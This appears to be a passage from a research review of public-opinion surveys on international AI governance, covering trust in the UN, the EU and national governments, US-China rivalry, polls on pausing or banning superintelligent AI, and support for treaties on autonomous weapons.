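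The results also differ greatly between countries, which the pooled figures don't show. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the first option than the second. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain.

| Country | International over national | Safety over innovation | Government over firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 | +14.2 | −3.0* |
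| India | +5.4 | +3.0* | +1.6* |
| Brazil | +4.6 | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| Germany | +4.2 | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| United States | +0.4* | +16.8 | +2.8 |
| China | −4.0 | +1.3* | +10.5 |

Five of the seven publics prefer international rules, Americans show no clear preference, and Chinese respondents prefer national ones, most strongly for warfare. The margin of error for the American result is about 1.3 points, so Americans are very unlikely to have a preference as large as Germany's. Their average could be near zero because many are indifferent, or because about as many want international rules as want national ones.

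The two publics least keen on international rules are in the countries whose participation would matter most to an AI agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers are less supportive of international governance because of their country's competitive position, as research on trade and the environment has found. That is plausible, but two countries are too few to establish it, and they differ from the other five in many other ways. General attitudes to cooperation may explain part of the American result. Most Brazilians and Indians favour working with other countries even if it means giving up some sovereignty, while Americans' views are more evenly spread.

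### Does confidence in the UN make a difference?

In the experiment, internationalists had a stronger preference for international AI rules. Among people who reject giving up sovereignty to solve global problems, the group most likely to campaign against an AI treaty, it made almost no difference whether the rules were international. However, they weren't told how much control their country would lose.

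Confidence in the UN mattered less than internationalism. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about it after the experiment and found that people with more confidence had a slightly stronger preference for international rules, a difference they call modest. They hadn't planned this comparison, and it was one of several, which makes a chance result more likely. Their supplement is also inconsistent about who counted as having high confidence. The methods section leaves out everyone who answered at the midpoint of the scale, while the caption for this comparison describes a split at the median.

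Internationalism alone could also produce the slight difference, since people who favour cooperation probably have more confidence in the UN as well.

Data on social position also suggest that confidence in international institutions has only a small effect on people's views on AI. If the effect were large, elites, who generally have more of this confidence, should be noticeably keener on international AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers with people who met none of these criteria. International rules gained only 1.5 points more among the professionals and managers, a difference that could be due to chance.

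Even so, a proposal for a UN agency might well divide people who trust the UN from people who don't. The proposals never mentioned the UN, so people who distrust it had no particular reason to reject them. Trust did affect choices about bodies that the proposals named. People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government rules to company rules, and that preference was weaker among people with more confidence in technology companies.

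### Choosing someone to run advanced AI

Sargent and colleagues asked about trust directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research organisation. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48 percent gave it a 10.

The researchers then asked whom people would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, no oversight and "none of the above".

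"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, and many people probably meant that, because the list had no "don't know" option. But someone who has considered all the candidates and trusts none of them could also give this answer. A new AI agency would find that person much harder to win over than someone who hasn't thought about the question.

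The question also combines operating AI with inspecting it, so someone who wants private firms to do the first and an international body to do the second could name only one. And it isn't clear what people thought a "multinational partnership" was. Some may have pictured a treaty organisation, others a shared research centre, and a few a joint venture between multinational companies.

Sargent and colleagues used a statistical model called a multinomial logit to find out which kinds of people gave which answer. The model compares each answer with "none of the above", holding respondents' other measured characteristics constant. Each extra point that people gave to the importance of monitoring AI was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership instead of "none of the above" (coefficient 0.208, odds ratio e^0.208 ≈ 1.23).

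Suppose that among people who rate monitoring at 5, 20 choose a multinational partnership for every 40 who choose "none of the above". Among similar people, the model predicts about 25 for every 40 at a rating of 6 and about 57 for every 40 at a rating of 10.

The odds ratio compares a partnership with "none of the above", so it doesn't show how a partnership compares with the US government. The US government's coefficient is 0.111, meaning that people who cared more about monitoring were also more likely to choose the government over "none of the above". The two coefficients differ by 0.097, so each extra point raised the odds of choosing a partnership over the government by about 10 percent. People who want AI monitored lean towards both, perhaps slightly more towards the partnership.

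The same reasoning explains why people who cared more about American leadership in AI were also more likely to name a multinational partnership. They were more likely to name every option instead of "none of the above", probably because they had stronger opinions about AI in general. If we compare the partnership with the US government, each extra point given to American leadership lowered the odds of choosing the partnership by about 7 percent.

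Concern about Chinese leadership in AI had a larger effect, with each extra point of concern lowering the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government by about 17 percent.

Support for multinational partnerships also came disproportionately from better-off Americans, even if partnerships led among the named options. The odds of choosing a partnership over "none of the above" were more than twice as high for people with household incomes above $50,000 as for people with incomes below $25,000.

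### Whom do people trust to regulate AI now?

From January to April 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country and three major powers to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55 percent trusted their own country, 53 percent the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

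The EU's figure is impressive, since 16 of the 25 countries surveyed don't belong to it. But trust in the EU varied widely, from 72 percent in Nigeria to 26 percent in Brazil. Americans trusted their own country (44 percent) and the EU (43 percent) about equally, and only 13 percent trusted China. People's trust in their own country varied even more, from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece.

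People seem to extrapolate here too. Across the nine EU members that Pew surveyed, publics that trust their own country more also tend to trust the EU more, with a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across all 25 countries the correlation is about 0.5. Greeks trusted the EU less than any other surveyed member's public did, but they still trusted it more than they trusted Greece, by 38 percent to 22, perhaps because they have given up on their own government. Extrapolation isn't the only explanation for the correlation, because member governments help to write and enforce EU rules, so a German who trusts Germany has some reason to trust the EU as well.

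Nigeria is the clearest exception. Only 46 percent of Nigerians trusted their own country to regulate AI, 26 points fewer than trusted the EU.

People were much more likely to trust the EU or the United States to regulate AI if they viewed it favourably. In Poland, 61 percent of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17 percent of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the figures for the United States were 57 and 12 percent. In Germany, 43 percent of people who like the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78 percent of those who don't. Most respondents can't have studied the EU's AI rules, so their answers probably reflect their general opinion of the EU rather than their views on AI.

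People may not trust a country to regulate AI just because it is good at building it. In a 2026 Public First poll of 15 countries, clear majorities in 11 thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

People who worry about AI tend to trust its potential regulators less. In Greece, 62 percent of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30 percent of those who were more concerned than excited. Poushter and colleagues found similar gaps in many countries, for all four regulators. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people who saw AI as a greater risk had less confidence in their government, with a correlation of −0.26.

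The people with most reason to want strict rules have the least faith in the bodies that might write them, so public worry may not produce support for a strong regulator. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of earlier polls, similarly found that the public generally supported international governance of AI but often had only low to middling trust in governments or technology companies to manage it well.

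Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

In three rounds of surveys between March and August 2025, respondents consistently thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. They trusted their chatbots but not the companies that make them. The preference for AI over representatives probably reflects a low opinion of politicians more than a considered wish for AI to govern, and it would be an odd basis for a regime meant to keep AI under control.

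### Does trust raise support for limits on AI?

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who trust institutions are more willing to restrict AI. They analysed answers from 1,099 American adults, surveyed in 2023, about slowing AI development and banning certain kinds of AI, including systems smarter than humans. They measured trust in governments with one question about how far people trusted governments as a part of the AI system and two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

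A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary between people. Among people with equal trust in AI companies and in AI technology, when trust in governments was one standard deviation higher, support for a slowdown was 0.23 standard deviations higher, or about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Support for bans was 0.20 standard deviations higher.

The measure included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which someone can believe without trusting them to use that power properly. When Bullock and colleagues dropped those questions, the effect fell to 0.09 standard deviations for both policies, or about a seventh of a point for a slowdown.

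In the raw data, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust AI companies and chatbots, and people who trust those see less need for a slowdown. Among people with equal trust in the companies and the technology, those who trusted governments more were more supportive of slowing AI. This second comparison is a better guide to what would happen if a government became more trustworthy and nothing else changed, although a survey taken at one time can't prove cause. The raw correlation is more useful for predicting who will support a slowdown.

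Support for restricting AI was more closely tied to perceived risk than to trust. People who saw AI as one standard deviation riskier were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of a slowdown and 0.59 more supportive of bans, several times the effect of trust in governments.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and the view that AI requires regulation, but their estimate was close to the American survey's. In the seven countries, people with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher on support for regulation than people with low trust, on a seven-point scale. The difference in the American survey was a seventh of a point. If trust in government has any effect on support for limits, it is probably small.

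Neither study measured whether trust in an international body affects support for limits on AI. Bullock and colleagues asked about "governments" without saying whose. Yet two of the three bans in their survey, on very large AI data centres and on sentient AI, were global, so no single government could impose them. An American who trusts the US government but not China's might answer differently about a domestic ban and a global one, but the survey combined all three bans in a single score.

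### The UN, or just the word "international"?

People could have preferred international rules by three points simply because they like the word "international". It sounds cooperative, and they give up nothing by agreeing with it in a survey. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, so the word can't appeal to everyone equally, but its appeal might still explain the result in the other countries.

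Support for international rules varied with the subject. International rules had an advantage of 5.0 points for warfare, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Lundgren and Tallberg explain this by the greater danger that military AI poses across borders. But the introduction to the warfare questions mentioned concerns about "international laws of war", while the other two introductions didn't contain the word "international". Some of the extra support may have come from that reminder, which makes the variation weaker evidence that people were thinking about the problem.

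The preference also grew during the survey. Each person answered about the three subjects in random order, and the advantage for international rules rose from roughly 2 points on the first subject to 5 points on the last. A settled preference wouldn't more than double in a few minutes. People may have been forming their opinions as they answered, or they may have grown tired and started choosing whatever sounded better.

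For another experiment, reported in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people online in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Respondents chose between pairs of agreements that varied at random in four ways. Every agreement was international, so the word "international" gave none of them an advantage.

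- Between 40 and 160 of the world's 195 countries would take part.
- The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together would lead the drafting.
- Enforcement would be global, multilateral, domestic or absent.
- The agreement would deal with one problem, such as autonomous weapons or user data, or with AI risk in general.

People most strongly preferred broad participation, as in the climate experiments. They also wanted some form of enforcement and preferred UN leadership across the countries surveyed. The number of participating countries varied separately from the leader, so people weren't choosing the UN just because they expected it to bring in more members. The results are preliminary, but they are the best evidence so far that naming an existing global institution can make an AI agreement more attractive.

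Still, respondents could have preferred the UN without trusting it. The alternatives were two rival powers, a union of European states and a pair of large developing countries. Of the five options, only the UN includes all six of the countries where respondents lived. A Japanese man who thinks the UN is slow and unable to enforce its decisions might still choose it over an agreement led by China. Fewer people might choose the UN if the alternative were a new independent body, the kind of monitor that people favoured in Bechtel and Scheve's climate experiment.

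An experiment could settle much of this by describing an AI inspectorate with the same powers and members to three groups, calling it a UN agency for one, a new independent agency for another and an unnamed "international body" for the third. If the unnamed body received as much support as the UN agency, the UN's name would be adding nothing to that support. If the UN's name raised support among people who had earlier said they trust the UN and lowered it among people who don't, while both viewed the other two bodies similarly, trust in the UN would be the likely reason.

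Even a real preference for the UN might not extend to the most dangerous uses of AI. When Gallego and colleagues asked people which risks concerned them most, they most often named autonomous weapons and job losses. But when people chose between agreements, they favored those on user data. The researchers can't yet explain this difference, but suggest that people may expect privacy rules to work better. If so, strong support for a data protection agreement wouldn't necessarily show that the public would accept inspections of the laboratories that build advanced AI.

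Most of these studies also leave out the costs of regulation. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a related project in the same six countries, Gallego and Kuo gave people arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government regulation. In most policy areas, the arguments about costs reduced support more than the others did. Respondents who chose international rules in the seven-country experiment had heard nothing about slower growth, higher prices or a lost lead over a rival, all of which opponents of a real agreement would raise.

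## Does support for technology agreements survive rivalry between states?

An agreement to limit a dangerous technology requires people to trust both the institution that checks compliance and the other countries that sign. They may trust one and not the other. An American might think international inspectors are honest and skilled but expect China to hide a data centre from them. Another might expect China to comply, because its leaders also fear losing control of AI, but think any UN inspectorate would be ineffective.

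Rivalry mainly damages voters' trust in the other countries. The amount of trust a voter needs to support an agreement depends on how dangerous she thinks the technology is. Suppose she rates an AI catastrophe as a loss of 100 and China pulling ahead as a loss of 5. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if her country and China both race, 7 percent if only China continues and 1 percent if both stop.

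| What happens | Her expected loss |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 10 |
| Both stop | 1 |
| Only the United States stops | 7 + 5 = 12 |

She doesn't want the United States to stop alone, because 12 is worse than 10. Whether she should support an agreement depends on *q*, the chance that China complies. The agreement is better than racing if

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 12 < 10

which holds whenever *q* is above 18 percent. So she can think that China will probably cheat and still want the agreement.

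Voters with other assumptions would need much more trust in China. One who also expected a loss of 3 from delayed medicines and lost growth would have to be 45 percent sure that China would comply. One who thought catastrophe only a tenth as likely would have to be 84 percent sure, even if she expected no loss from delay. Polls that leave out cheating and delay may therefore overstate support for a treaty. Even so, deep distrust of China isn't enough to show that a treaty is unpopular.

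### How Americans and Chinese see each other

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. According to *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), the surveys measured how much people trusted different actors to lead global efforts to govern AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between.

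Li's ranking is better evidence about which countries could lead an AI body than about which could join one. A treaty doesn't require countries to accept a rival as leader. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control agreements, though neither public would have wanted the other side in charge. An American who ranks China last as a leader might still expect it to keep a promise that inspectors can check.

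Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society and people who supported international cooperation had more trust in every actor, including the rival. He suggests that talking about shared benefits and collaboration could narrow the trust gap. It might, but some people rate everything generously, which would produce the same pattern. The finding is also awkward for anyone who wants limits on AI, because the people readiest to trust the other side include those most pleased with the technology, who probably see less need for a treaty to restrain it.

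Most Americans who see China as hostile don't want a more distant relationship with it. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, found that 54 percent called China unfriendly or an enemy, but only 15 percent wanted a more distant relationship and 35 percent wanted a closer one. So at least 39 percent saw China as hostile but did not want more distance.

The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reports a similar result from the Committee of 100, a civic group of prominent Chinese Americans. In June 2025, most Americans favoured more cooperation on diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries. This shows support for cooperation in principle, which people can endorse without giving anything up.

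Pollsters study the Chinese public much less. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in China, like Americans, were less willing than others to accept international governance of AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* describes an older survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing. In that survey, 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6 percent supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. But about 91 percent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance in AI used for social services.

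For comparison, an American survey in 2023 estimated that 51 percent of adults would support a pause on AI and 25 percent would oppose one. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. If it is real, the two publics would want quite different things from a treaty on pausing AI, although both seem to favor rules.

### Polls on pausing or banning advanced AI

Few pollsters have asked about a treaty on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. YouGov did so in a survey of British voters commissioned in October 2023 by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on such systems. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60 percent supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. Seventy-eight percent supported a global watchdog for AI development, and 8 percent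 opposed one.

YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI again in January 2025. According to *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60 percent supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, and 63 percent supported prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself. These proposals were for regulation rather than a treaty. Support for a ban was the same in both polls, which is weak evidence that putting it in a treaty has little effect on support. ControlAI's summaries don't mention a rival that might break the ban or benefits that Britain would have to wait for.

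Recent American polls have mostly been about domestic law. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans.

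The bill would also direct the United States to seek agreements to prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Common Dreams describes the poll as covering the pause and the ban, but mentions neither those agreements nor what would happen if China ignored them. The 68 percent therefore measures support for American restraint.

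How firm that support is depends on the alternatives. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which wants more public oversight of AI. When the choice was between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63 percent preferred the ban and 17 percent preferred no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety standards, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards.

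In agree–disagree questions, 82 percent of the same voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Support for a fairly similar idea, a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe, was 61 points lower when voters could choose standards instead, probably because the standards were also meant to keep AI under human control. People seem to care more about keeping that control than about how it is done, so a treaty that set safety standards might well be more popular than one that stopped development.

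CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is consistent with the Data for Progress result, since a person can want to slow AI in general and ban only its most extreme form. But it makes the 68 percent a poor guide to how people would react to a pause lasting years.

### When China is in the question

American opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would hand the lead to China. Change Research, a polling company, tested that argument on 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might mean giving up the American lead, but doesn't give the size of that majority. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

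These voters would accept American restraint without any promise from China. Most people in climate surveys similarly said that their country should act even if others did less. If so many Americans would accept limits that bind only American companies, distrust of China shouldn't by itself turn them against an agreement that binds both countries.

But voters may not think the United States has much of a lead to lose. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were level, and 33 percent weren't sure. A warning about losing the lead is a weak argument against strict rules for people who believe China already has it. Some of them might care more about a warning that such rules would make it impossible to catch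 up.

Two other polls named China, and their results show how much the rest of the question matters. Balara (2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, and Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters in March 2026.

| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara (2025) | A careful approach to developing AI, to manage risks | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 to 20 |
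| Napolitan News Service | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is the bigger risk | 43 to 33, with 23 percent unsure |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78 to 8, with 14 percent unsure |

Mentioning China was not enough to destroy support for caution. If it were, both of the first two results should have been close, but the Fox News result is about as lopsided as the result of the AI Policy Institute's question about having no regulation. However, a "careful" approach is easy to support, and it doesn't have to involve any laws. Napolitan asked about "strict government regulations", told people that these might let China lead, and let them say that they weren't sure. Caution still won by ten points, but without a majority.

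Americans also care about the AI race, though perhaps less than politicians do. Pew found that 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34 percent thought it somewhat important and 22 percent thought it mattered little or not at all. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes stronger feelings among 2,000 Americans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll with results closer to Pew's. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

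People can want their country to lead and also want caution, and older Americans are more likely to want each. Pew found that 56 percent of people aged 65 and over gave high importance to American leadership, compared with 26 percent of people under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Change Research similarly found in March 2025 that a majority of voters wanted stricter rules at home and a majority wanted to slow China's AI development.

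An agreement that limited both countries could satisfy both wishes, as long as people expected China to comply. Without one, voters who want to slow China down have to rely on measures such as export controls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI. Such controls might give China a reason to negotiate, or convince it that the United States wants to win rather than stop.

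American voters split almost evenly on the most direct recent question about working with other countries. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favoured independence (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In the same poll, 80 percent thought regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Support for limiting AI is therefore much broader than support for working with other countries to limit it.

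In these polls, no respondents were told that China had signed a treaty on advanced AI and might secretly break it. Measuring how rivalry affects support would require an experiment in which some respondents received this warning and others did not. Researchers should also tell some respondents that China had refused to join, because people may react differently to refusal than to cheating.

### What sponsors can and can't explain

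Organisations with a policy to promote paid for many of the polls on banning AI. For example, the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* describes the institute's work as educating people about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI" to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and mentions a sister organisation that does advocacy.

A poll's sponsor can raise measured support for its policy by choosing which alternative respondents compare it with. The AI Policy Institute published two versions of a question about local data centres. A ban won 57 to 21 against data centres with no AI rules, but lost 38 to 47 against data centres with safety rules. The institute could have published only the first version to show that Americans want bans. It deserves some credit for publishing both, with the full question wording, though the finding that safety rules beat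 a ban suits an organisation that favours oversight.

Sponsors on the other side of the China debate can also word questions to favor their position. American Compass, a conservative think tank, supports a tough line on trade with China. American Compass (2026) asked 1,000 people whether China's private companies are separate from its military, or whether the Communist Party controls both, so that anything that helps one "can also help the other". Seventy percent chose the second view. The word "can" makes that statement hard to reject, and people had no third option. A company that sells chips to China could have asked about American jobs and gotten an answer more favorable to trade.

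Pollsters without an obvious stake also find that Americans want more caution in general, so sponsorship can't explain that preference. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by random sampling. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent too slowly. Even among Republicans, whose president has cited China as a reason not to slow down, 54 percent said too fast.

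These independent polls mostly cover the pace of development and the need for regulation. Advocacy groups have asked most of the questions about banning superintelligence, so there are fewer independent results to compare with theirs. The groups' polls show fairly well whether people find such a ban attractive when they first hear of it, but they are unreliable for the exact percentage.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and Fox News have both polled people on international coordination. The institute found 55 percent in favour and 26 percent against. Among those with a view, 68 percent were in favour, compared with 51 percent in the Fox News poll. But the institute asked about coordinating standards with allies, while Fox News asked about "other countries" and offered acting independently as the alternative. Those differences could explain the gap without any bias on the institute's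 part. They also suggest that people accept cooperation with allies more readily, although a treaty on advanced AI would need to include China.

### Autonomous weapons and military AI

Weapons are the hardest test for an agreement, because a country that gives them up may face an enemy that hasn't. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer than any of the polls on superintelligence to putting that problem to the public. The programme, at the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025 and briefed them on a proposed treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can use AI to fire on targets without human control. The treaty would ban the development of these weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban.

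People then judged arguments for and against the treaty. At least 60 percent found the argument convincing that restraint by the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies that decide to use such weapons. Yet 74 percent favoured the treaty in the end, so at least 34 percent both accepted this argument and supported the treaty. Many of them presumably thought the danger of the weapons getting out of control was greater, since even more people found the arguments for the treaty convincing.

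Republicans and Democrats supported the treaty about equally, at 75 and 77 percent. This is surprising because the parties split over coordinating AI regulation in the Fox News poll. A ban on a frightening weapon may appeal to people who dislike the idea of international coordination, or the briefing may have brought the parties together. If a specific agreement can be more popular than the general idea behind it, polls on the general idea may understate support for the agreement.

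The Maryland result has some weaknesses. Respondents came from online panels that anyone can join, and they read a balanced briefing, which few voters in a real campaign would do. Support had also fallen seven points from 81 percent in March 2024, a larger drop than chance would normally produce if the earlier sample was about as big. The argument about enemies concerned countries that openly use the weapons rather than a country that signs the treaty and cheats.

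For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

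The fully autonomous defence system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the neutral point only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People accepted the other uses more readily, especially non-lethal ones. Chinese and Taiwanese respondents supported military AI more overall and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses.

These ratings seem hard to reconcile with the 74 percent of Americans who want a treaty against autonomous weapons. Part of the explanation is that the nine-country survey described a defensive system, which is easier to accept. A person can also approve of a weapon while other countries are free to have it, yet prefer that no country had it. Arms control depends on people who think this way, because they will support giving up a weapon only if other countries give it up too.

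Jungherr and his colleagues found that people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that people with little confidence would see more need for it. They measured confidence with three statements, on whether international rules help secure peace, whether common rules have made the world more prosperous, and whether the order can manage global crises. Each extra point of confidence went with 0.10 points more support for military AI. The effect is small but clearly different from zero. By comparison, each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits went with 0.45 points more support.

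People who believe in international rules may also trust their own armed forces to use AI responsibly, or some respondents may just choose high numbers for everything. People who saw AI as riskier were also more supportive of military AI, again by 0.10 points, which is another surprising result and gives the second explanation some support. Jungherr and colleagues suggest instead that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may not want to leave it to the enemy. If so, warnings about AI could increase demand for weapons as well as for treaties.

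Trust in rival powers made little difference to support for military AI. The survey asked how far people trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. Trust in China had no clear association with support in any of the nine countries, not even in Taiwan or the United States. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, but support was only about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher at the bottom of the trust scale than at the top. General willingness to use military force mattered more, with support rising 0.17 points for each extra point on that scale.

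These small effects count against the idea that people judge military AI mainly by how much they trust the rival country. They don't prove that distrust of China or Russia would have little influence on a vote about arms control, because supporting military AI isn't the same as opposing a treaty to limit it.

### Other technologies

Support for cooperating with a rival depends on the technology. In May 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether American companies should share research with Chinese companies. Thirty-nine percent were willing to share medical research, but only 10 percent were willing to share AI research and 53 percent opposed it. A new medicine helps patients in both countries, while an AI breakthrough may also help China's army. This difference could affect support for an AI treaty that required laboratories to share safety research or open their systems to foreign inspectors.

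Many Americans want a limit on nuclear weapons that applies to everyone. YouGov listed 13 countries and asked which should be allowed to have their own nuclear weapons. Forty-four percent said none of them should, while 31 percent picked the United States and 11 percent picked China. YouGov didn't ask how anyone would make sure that China and Russia had destroyed their weapons.

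## Does public opinion decide whether governments cooperate?

Governments often ignore what their citizens tell pollsters about international agreements. Most Americans with an opinion opposed leaving the WHO, but the United States left anyway. Public opinion matters most when citizens vote directly on an agreement, or when a politician builds a campaign on dislike of an institution. Otherwise, governments are largely free to sign, ignore or leave agreements.

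### Referendums and withdrawals

In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected the terms creditors had set for further loans. Eight days later, the Greek government accepted a new loan programme on terms at least as strict. In June 2016, 52 percent of British voters chose to leave the EU, and Britain did leave in 2020.

Britain could leave the European Union without anyone's permission, but Greece needed money from creditors who hadn't changed their minds. A referendum can therefore end a country's cooperation more easily than it can change the terms.

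Stefanie Walter, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, has led a research project on votes like these. CORDIS's *The Mass Politics of Disintegration*, an EU summary of the project, describes a popular backlash in which countries try on their own to renegotiate or leave international agreements. Walter told CORDIS that scholars had spent decades studying how institutions are created and function, but much less time on how they are challenged.

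In *Noncooperation by Popular Vote* (2018), Walter and three colleagues analysed a poll taken the day before the Greek referendum. People who expected a No vote to force Greece out of the euro were much more likely to vote Yes than people who expected it to lead to new talks. Many No voters apparently wanted a better deal and thought they could get one. So a vote against an agreement can reflect how voters expect other governments to respond, regardless of their views on the institutions involved.

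Other governments then face what Walter calls an accommodation dilemma. Generous terms for a departing country preserve more of the benefits of working with it but make leaving look attractive to voters elsewhere. Harsh terms deter those voters but leave everyone worse off. In her surveys of EU citizens during the Brexit talks, she found signs that Britain's example encouraged some people and deterred others. Deterrence would be harder for a climate agreement, because a country that leaves can free-ride on those that stay.

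These withdrawals do not seem to have followed a collapse in public support for cooperation. Walter (2021), in *The Backlash Against Globalization*, reviewed the research and found no large swing in opinion. Instead, parties and leaders sceptical of globalisation had gained influence and made it a political issue. De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021), in *Politicizing International Cooperation*, similarly emphasise political entrepreneurs and the openings that a political system gives them, such as referendums. Political entrepreneurs are politicians who gain support by raising issues that established parties would rather avoid.

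If that is right, average trust in an institution is a poor guide to whether a government will leave it. A country where 30 percent of people detest the WHO could leave if the governing party depends on their votes, while a country where 60 percent mildly distrust it could stay for decades because nobody campaigns on the subject.

Governments can also stop cooperating without leaving an institution, for example by blocking its decisions or denouncing it at home. *Beyond Exit* (2024) points out that only a few populist governments have withdrawn from international institutions, and distinguishes four types of disengagement. Counting withdrawals would therefore miss some of the effect of public hostility.

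### Do voters make governments keep their promises?

International law has no police and few courts with real power over states. Chilton and Linos write in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* that many theories explain its influence by its effect on what individuals want. Voters who care whether their country keeps its treaty commitments can then press their leaders to comply.

For voters to hold a government to a commitment, they have to know about it, mind if the government breaks it, notice when that happens and let it affect their vote. Experiments mostly test whether people mind, because the researchers tell participants about the commitment and the breach. In the border-closure experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, for example, participants seemed to care about their country's promise to follow WHO guidance.

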